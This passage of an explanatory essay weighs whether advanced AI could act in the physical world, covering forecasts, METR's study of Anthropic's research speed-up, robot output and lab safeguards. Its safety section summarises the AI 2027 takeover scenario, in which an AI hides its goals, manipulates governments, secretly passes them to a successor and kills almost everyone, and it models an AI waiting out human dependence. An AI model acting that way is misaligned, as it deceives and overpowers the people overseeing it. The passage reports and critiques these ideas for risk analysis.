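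Analyses like this have sometimes worked. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI uses the example to show that careful engineering on paper can identify what is possible, but admits that it picked successful examples. The 41-year gap also shows how much work can remain after someone has the right idea. Some of that time went on design work that an AI could have done faster, and some on building and testing engines. Nobody has worked out the proportions, which the project formula needs.

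If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. So an analyst can set a minimum for what superintelligence could do without predicting how it would think. A finding that the human-level AIs could not build nanotechnology would be less conclusive, because smarter ones might find a method they had missed.

### Signs that a bottleneck is loosening

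The time between physical results and the number of results a project needs are more informative signs of whether a physical bottleneck is loosening than counts of papers, drug candidates or robot designs. Faster thinking alone could raise those counts, so a rise would not show that the bottleneck was loosening.

McGrew's company, Arda, is trying to speed up both planning and physical work. InternetUA reports that an engineer at the defence company Anduril used Arda's software to simulate the assembly of an actuator in 90 minutes, a planning task that used to take several days. Arda's more ambitious target is to adapt an automated production line to a new design in seven days. Such lines usually take about half a year to build and become useless when a part changes shape, whereas workers assembling by hand can switch to a new design in a week. If Arda succeeded in ordinary factories, this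 physical step would be about 26 times faster.

In robot manufacturing, a good sign would be several years of output growing fast enough to double in well under three years, including for established types of robot. Production of more than 500,000 humanoid robots a year would show that manufacturers had found more precision reducers or a way to do without them.

Laboratories could report how many rounds of experiments they needed for each success. If a company that used to need 40 rounds to find a working catalyst began to need only ten for problems of similar difficulty, its AI would have cut the time spent on experiments to a quarter. The equivalent in medicine would be for a regulator to accept a simulation or an early blood test in place of part of a long trial, and for the drugs approved this way to work as often as others.

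A single improvement of this kind would fit both McGrew's view and Forethought's. McGrew expects automation to bring one large gain, after which equipment again limits the speed of progress, while Forethought expects each gain to help produce the next. If the time to adapt a production line fell from six months to seven days and stayed there for years, that would favor McGrew's view. If it instead kept falling, to two days and later to a few hours, without people specially preparing each factory, the case for an industrial explosion would be much stronger.

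## How do forecasters judge the claim?

Most of the well-known forecasts of late 2026 give a date for AI that replaces researchers or outperforms experts, but few give one for AI that can build a factory. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) writes that many people who work on AI expect it to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, then to become far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task, and then to transform the world very shortly afterwards. Someone can accept the forecasts about AI research and superintelligence and still doubt the rapid transformation, which depends much more on machines and factories.

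### What each forecast counts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a series of milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) adds two harder milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, so it could apparently qualify without being able to do physical work such as plumbing.

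The forecasting site Metaculus asks when general AI will arrive, and its criteria include a physical task. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and do very well on a broad academic exam and a set of programming problems. Given a suitable robot body and instructions that a person could follow, it must also assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. A system that was superintelligent in Bostrom's sense but couldn't handle small parts well enough to build the car would not count. Current language models could probably pass the exam and the programming test, so the forecast date may now depend mostly on the assembly task.

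Wording can matter more than the choice of forecaster. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Both questions include physical work.

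| Target | Forecaster | Is physical action required? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces a company's software engineers | Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | No | Median of mid-2028 |
| AI replaces the best AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No | Likely in 2027 |
| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No, if this means white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
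| AI matches the best experts in every field | Patel, November 2026 | Unclear | By 2030 |
| Full automation | Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Yes, if taken literally | Median of 2040 |
| General AI that can assemble a model car | Metaculus users, 2025 | Yes | Median in the early 2030s |
| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | Yes | Median of 2116 |

The targets that require physical action have later dates, but the physical requirement may not be the reason. The forecasts come from different people, and the Metaculus and survey figures are older than the AI results of 2026. A fair comparison would need one forecaster to give dates for the same ability with and without a robot body, and the table has no such pair.

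### METR's study of Anthropic

The evidence that most changed forecasters' views in late 2026 came from inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear specifications. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80%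 of the current acceleration.

The estimate is quite fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to these tests than its competitors' are.

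Outsiders can't easily settle this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Much also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

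If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If computing power supplies between a third and a half of normal progress and keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra gives the same range but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

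Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function that gives the two equal weight, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' work. To make discoveries two to three times as fast, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. They have also used up some of the easier ideas during a year of rapid progress, which brings Cotra's estimate of the required speedup to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12 times.

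On these numbers, a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work has only doubled the pace of progress, in a field where experiments need processors but no laboratory. This fits McGrew's argument that AI research is short of experiments. However, METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

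METR was also stricter than Anthropic about an earlier set of models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's study is good evidence that a software intelligence explosion may be starting, but none of the evidence here measures how well a scientific agent runs a laboratory. The study affects forecasts of physical ability only if better AI leads to better robots and experiments.

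### Why some forecasters now expect 2027 or 2030

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in 2026, mostly to earlier dates. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began to favour a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They subtract one from the speed-up multiple, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and extend the trend. As an invented example, suppose AI makes programmers twice as fast, so the result is one. If that number doubled every four months, it would reach eight after a year, and programmers would be nine times as fast as without AI. The new method changed the group's forecasts very little.

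METR's report changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts a lot. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure they use. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development substantially.

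They estimate this date in several ways. The simplest method extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks that AI automates give late 2027, and its staff's estimates of their own speed-up give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027. If the runs must also match a smaller effect in May, the date is later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs than in most of the others.

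The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from one company and several use the same METR estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were closer to 1.3. AI's share would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24, within the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. In that case, the report would have given Greenblatt no reason to move any forecast earlier.

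Patel changed position over the same few months. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel cites METR's study and the year's results in mathematics, along with figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. (The OpenAI figure shows how much researchers used the agents, which may have grown faster than the benefit.)

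A reader who used AI at work every day objected that nothing like this was happening there. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, largely accepts the observation. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and thinks it is "totally wrong" to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. The forecast for 2030 therefore depends on automated AI research producing models much better than today's.

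The AI Futures Project's milestones include no physical requirement, so the group could be right about 2027 even if robots still couldn't handle laundry reliably in 2035. Patel's target is harder to classify because experts "in every field" include surgeons and glassblowers, whose expertise is partly manual skill, and an AI could know everything a surgeon knows without being able to operate.

### Reasons to expect less

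Ramez Naam, a futurist known for predicting the fall in solar prices, doubts that AI self-improvement can become a runaway process. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. In a simplified model, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement r times as large. If r is below 1, the improvements shrink toward zero and add up to 1/(1 − r) times the first. Naam's estimate would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, so the later improvements would add only 11% to 25% to the first.

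One of Naam's arguments in September, before METR's report, was that there were no signs of acceleration. METR has since found some. But progress can speed up without becoming self-sustaining, and Anthropic was also adding computing power throughout the period. Naam and Cotra both think ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about whether AI's help will grow faster than the difficulty. Naam also admits that other forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and says, "I could well be next."

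*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time, in theory, only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes quickly approaches zero. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes six months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. An unlimited number of generations would then fit into a single year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months. If each generation took at least a month, there could be at most 12 a year, though that could still be extremely fast. If each generation also needed new chip factories, which take years to build, the cycle would be far longer.

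In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Noah Smith, who published Naam's post, doubts that AI safety debates should centre on this question.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees with much of what the AI Futures Project expects in the near term. He thinks models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of processors within a few years (Lambert, 2026, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*). He also considers it reasonable to expect AI to automate much of the research on a model's basic design and training data in two to three years. Engineers can measure how fast a model trains or how much an answer costs, so AI can improve both by trial and error.

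Lambert doesn't expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature", and accepts that they may gain no economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. In biology and chemistry, Lambert expects AI to find many connections between specialities whose researchers rarely talk to each other. This could lead to cures for most cancers, or it could just speed up what science was already doing. Lambert mainly distinguishes work that a computer can easily score from everything else, and doesn't single out physical work, though much of it would be hard to score.

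Erdil has thought most explicitly about physical ability. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed why AI might master mathematics long before it gains ordinary competence. Erdil's argument adds to Moravec's paradox a way to predict which skills will be hard for machines. Improving a chess program from club player to world champion level took about 100,000 times more computing power, counting improvements in software. People's brains differ very little in size, so such a wide range of ability suggests that evolution never optimised the brain for chess. Most adults are about equally good at using a fork or turning a screw, which suggests that evolution worked on those skills for a long time and that they will be harder for machines to match.

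Barnett proposed assembling IKEA furniture as a reasonable test. Most people can do it, but an ordinary factory robot that repeats fixed movements can't. Erdil also thought AI couldn't adapt plans to changing circumstances. His example was Claude playing the computer game Pokémon. It had read many guides but still took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. This is similar to the failure of the robot that gripped a pot badly until someone mentioned the handles.

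Erdil admits that the argument from evolution has counterexamples, and recent results with robots give it mixed support. Mathematics did come well before manual skills. But the best language model's success rate on XDOF's two-armed robot then doubled in two months, which would be surprising if manual skills were bound to improve slowly.

Erdil has moved toward earlier dates as well. In 2025, he expected AI to be able to do every job that can in principle be done remotely by around 2055. In a debate on 27 November 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of roughly the same outcome before 2028 at 35–65%. The disagreement is large, but smaller than it seems from comparing Erdil's 2040 with the AI Futures Project's 2027, because those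 dates are for different milestones.

### Whose forecasts have held up?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about the future of AI, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic.

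| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
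| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests in the table were well above average and still far too low.

Revenue is a particular problem for Erdil because he considers it a better guide than mathematics. In November 2023, he expected the leading AI companies to reach perhaps $30 billion to $100 billion a year in revenue in ten years. By Todd's figures, Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, less than three years later. Erdil acknowledged in 2025 that revenue was growing faster than he had expected.

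*AI 2027* has one of the better records, though it predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to 75%. Todd puts overall progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo helped write both the scenario and the grading, but the predictions were specific enough for other people to check.

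This record is a good reason to take early dates for AI research seriously. It is much weaker evidence about physical ability, because the measures in the table cover mathematics, software, use at work and revenue, and none involves a robot or a laboratory experiment.

The closest thing to a forecast about the physical world in Todd's account is a prediction about the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, though they underestimated what AI would be able to work out. Physical bottlenecks could be part of the reason the economy has changed slowly, but companies can also be slow to adopt software that needs no equipment.

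Todd concludes from these errors that a low test score can become a high one surprisingly quickly, because when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. This might apply to robots too. Someone who saw language models fail nearly every kitchen task early in 2026 could have made the same mistake that forecasters made about FrontierMath. Robots mostly completed Holson's household challenges within months, which is a small example of people expecting too little. But the trends for language models controlling robots cover only a few months, and forecasters were wrong about mathematics and code even with several years of data.

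A useful forecasting record on physical ability would need questions that can be settled with little argument. One good question would be when an agent will complete 100 consecutive experiments in a laboratory it has never used, with no human help after the samples arrive. Another, based on Barnett's furniture example, would be when a robot will unpack and assemble a bookcase in an ordinary living room.

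## What does the claim mean to AI safety researchers?

AI safety researchers worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. How dangerous such an AI would be depends on how much harm it could do, and whether it could keep running, without human help. Both depend partly on its ability to act in the physical world. An AI that only writes text needs someone to carry out its plans, and every AI needs power stations, spare parts and new chips.

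An interactive web page, *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, models the problem of survival with three quantities. H is human industry, M is industry that machines run by themselves, and C is the stock of working computers. H and M together provide a level of industrial support, S. Machine industry and computers then change as follows:

dM/dt = r_M · C · S · (1 − M) − δ · M

dC/dt = r_C · (S − C)

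Here r_M and r_C set the speed of each process, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. The second equation pulls C toward S, because computers can't outlast the industry that maintains them. Once C equals S, machines build new machines at a rate proportional to S². If an attack on people halved industrial support, this rate would eventually fall to a quarter of its earlier value. If that was too slow to replace worn-out machines, machine industry would decline, and so would the computers that depend on it.

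An AI in this model can avoid destroying itself by waiting until machine industry no longer needs people. The model's numbers are only illustrative, so they can't show how long the AI would have to wait.

### The takeover in AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, people slow down, bring in outside oversight and catch the misalignment in time. In the other, they keep racing, and the AI takes over about two and a half years after it becomes superintelligent. It spends much of that time getting people to build things.

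In the scenario, a superintelligent system called Agent-5 could attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it makes itself useful to company leaders, politicians and the armed forces instead. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual rules don't apply.

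Agent-5 directs human workers in these zones through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction. The workers convert existing factories to make robots, which then help build better factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange for a single successor to replace them, and it secretly inherits their goals. More zones open around the world. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

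So Agent-5 begins to direct industry at scale (the fourth degree of physical action) mostly by advising people (the first degree). It doesn't need dexterous robots at the start because people can do the manual work.

The scenario's robot numbers are very ambitious. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of about 82,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2026, already far above Epoch AI's estimate of current output. To get from 82,000 a year to a million a month by the end of 2028, output would have to double about seven times, or once every three to four months. The comparison is a little unfair, since the scenario counts robots of every kind and starts with converted factories.

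### Kaveh's objection

Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that superintelligence is possible. He complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the deaths of nearly everyone. This fairly describes *AI 2027*, which covers the killing in a few sentences.

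Kaveh thinks these writers treat the physical world like a chessboard, where a spectator can be confident that a much stronger player will win without knowing which moves they will make. Chess players can see the whole board, and a legal move always works, whereas someone shipping ore across an ocean has to deal with storms, strikes and broken cranes. Kaveh argues that hauling enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that preparing a coordinated worldwide attack without detection would be logistically impossible.

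The usual reply is that an AI could work through people, companies and machines that already exist. In *AI 2027*, people build the factories, investors pay for them, and governments approve them. The AI hides its intentions but doesn't need to hide the construction, so Kaveh's point about detection matters little until the final attack. By then, according to the scenario, the AI has captured governments and the media.

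But an AI that relies on people gives them many chances to stop it. Workers, investors and two rival governments would all have to keep cooperating for about two years. According to the scenario, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This seems doubtful, because typical lobbyists often lose, and Agent-5 would have to win every important decision.

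Showing that one scenario is unrealistic doesn't rule out the others. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a range of ways AI could kill all or almost all people, and presents them as possibilities people can work to avoid. If every scenario needs the same rapid build-up of machines, though, Kaveh's argument about material counts against all of them.

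An AI needs its own industry to outlive people, but it could do enormous harm without one if it weren't trying to survive, or if the people using it wanted to do harm. In those cases, the question about physical action is whether AI can help people carry out difficult work.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The others could use only the internet. Each person worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus, and was given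 goals but no instructions.

On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Other results favoured AI slightly. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the result was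 also consistent with no effect.

Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer, so this trial is by far the best evidence of its kind. Its result is also surprising, because tests on computers had suggested a far larger effect. In a post published by METR (2026), someone who helped run the trial writes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Scale Labs reports a computer-based study in which novices with AI scored higher than trained experts on several biology benchmarks.

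Many people attributed the difference to the novices' lack of tacit knowledge. The trial offers some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube, where a video can show how someone holds a pipette, as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the transcripts and notebooks. One task began with choosing materials, which needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right ones. Only 12 then completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt.

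Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied. This rate may overstate how well the others would have done, since people who chose correctly may have been more careful. Still, the models' bad advice was clearly part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Would-be attackers' inexperience may therefore protect the public less than the headline result suggests. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on this protection. They and Rodriguez work for SecureBio, an organisation concerned with biological threats.

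Good advice doesn't remove the physical work, though. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers already have the manual skills, so they may just be waiting for their experiments to finish.

The trial is weak evidence about the scenario in *AI 2027*, where a superintelligence watches people work and corrects them. Novices in the trial had to decide what to ask the AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The trial also didn't test experienced scientists, who might need help with ideas more than with technique.

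### Science without goals

Yoshua Bengio hopes to get the benefits of AI science without building agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but would not pursue goals in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

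If someone asked whether a new compound would damage the liver, for example, the Scientist AI might estimate a 30% chance. It would have no goal that depended on whether anyone made the compound. Bengio and colleagues also propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high.

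Much of science seems separable from agency. To predict a result or explain a strange reading, a system only has to answer a question. Choosing an experiment can also work this way, if the question is which test would best distinguish two explanations. In the oyster task that Claude Opus 5.5 failed, a system without goals could have recommended diluting the sample and let the laboratory staff decide whether to do it. A long research project is harder to separate from agency, because someone has to choose what to ask after every result.

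The most serious objection is that anyone with access to such a system could turn it into an agent. A short program could list 1,000 possible next steps, have the system estimate how likely each one is to lead to some goal, carry out the best one and start again with the result. This would be an agent loop like those in earlier sections, with a very good predictor inside it. A company whose rivals used such loops would be under pressure to use one too, since waiting for a person to approve each step takes time.

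Bengio's proposal would still remove the danger that safety researchers fear most, that an AI acquires goals in training and hides them, because the goal in such a loop comes from the person who wrote the program. Misuse would remain a danger, since a system that answers every question honestly would also answer someone planning an attack. Its owner would have to control who could use it and for what.

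### Limits on models and machines

Developers' safety frameworks set out which model abilities should trigger stronger precautions. The 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research, but none had a separate threshold for skill with robots. OpenAI's April 2025 framework came closest. Its "High" level for biology and chemistry included meaningful help to novices, which is roughly what Hong and colleagues tried to measure. Its "Critical" level included a model that could produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention, once someone connected it to the necessary equipment.

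This emphasis on knowledge is reasonable for a model that mainly gives advice. But as laboratories connect more machines to agents, the same model could be much more dangerous in one laboratory than in another. A test of the model alone can't show which equipment its users will connect.

Some of the proposed safeguards therefore apply to the equipment. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* reports that Anthropic's hardware standard lets the maker of a robot arm limit the speeds and angles an AI may use. In Ren and colleagues' system, agents can call only approved commands. An agent can help write new commands between experiments, but engineers must review the code before any agent can use it. Ren and colleagues also cite a call for a "safety harness" in self-driving laboratories, which would link an AI's intended actions to the experiment that runs, the monitoring of each action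 and trustworthy evidence of the result.

Machine limits are good at preventing accidents but do much less to prevent misuse, because they restrict each movement regardless of its purpose. A robot that moves permitted volumes of liquid at a permitted speed could be making a medicine or a poison.

Checking an experiment's purpose is harder, and few laboratories have to do it. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports that screening remains largely voluntary when a digital design becomes a physical experiment. Commercial cloud laboratories make this gap more worrying because a customer can design an experiment in one country and have robots carry it out in another. One proposal is for these laboratories to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to form a security consortium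 like the one synthetic DNA companies already have.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also want an agent's freedom to act to depend on the action's cost, risk and reversibility. An agent might be free to rerun a cheap dye test but need permission to heat a sealed vessel. For actions with serious consequences, they recommend a check against measurements that the agent doesn't control, because an agent can reason well from false assumptions about the world.

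AI safety researchers use the A-Lab dispute as a warning. A published correction has since described the "novel" compounds as new to the prediction platform rather than new to science, and removed one that had leaked from the training data. Independently checking what the robots had made would have been more useful than limiting how fast they moved.

Some of these safeguards will soon come under EU law. The Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, covers AI-based safety functions and machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, both for the first time. Manufacturers in high-risk categories will need an outside assessor and can no longer certify their own products. TNW suggests that a file limiting how an AI may move a robot arm could itself count as a regulated safety component, but this is its own interpretation and regulators may disagree.

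A robot can also hurt people by accident. Rachman and colleagues, writing in an AI policy newsletter by Google DeepMind staff, calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability would make 100 mistakes a day, and would need 99.99% reliability to make only one. They quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life in five to ten years. Two years earlier, Tan had estimated about ten years.

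Unreliable robots endanger the people around them, but they also make an AI takeover harder, because a machine economy that ran on them would constantly need people for tasks like picking up dropped parts. Making robots safe enough for a care home also makes them better replacements for those people, so ordinary progress on reliability does nothing to reduce the risk of a takeover.

### Capability and power

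Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that an AI's growing abilities will by themselves give it power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world through a long series of human decisions. They distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. For example, a brilliant adviser has little power if nobody listens.

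"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to adopt it. Each stage has its own speed limit. In the future the paper describes, much of people's work is controlling AI. The paper also argues that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent concept.

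Some people who take superintelligence seriously also make this useful distinction. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines one threshold for superintelligence as AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year "if given independent control of resources like labs and factories", so an AI could meet the definition without controlling a laboratory.

*AI 2027* argues that people will hand over control because the AI is so useful. In its scenario, governments give Agent-5 authority over factories because it gives excellent advice and because they fear falling behind China. The AI gains power through many separate decisions to trust it, each of which looks sensible at the time.

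Evidence from current agents mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. A study cited by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found that most agents in everyday use run for only a handful of steps before a person intervenes. But the teams that deployed the agents named reliability as their biggest obstacle. If unreliability is the main reason people intervene so soon, they will probably allow agents more freedom as they improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast therefore depends on institutions also having other reasons to stay cautious, such as legal liability or a preference for human judgment.

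The disagreement matters most for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient, and argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Someone who finds *AI 2027* plausible may think resilience would come too late, because *AI 2027* puts the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027, before the robot factories exist. Both sides could support screening at cloud laboratories, which would be worth having even if the only threat came from human customers.
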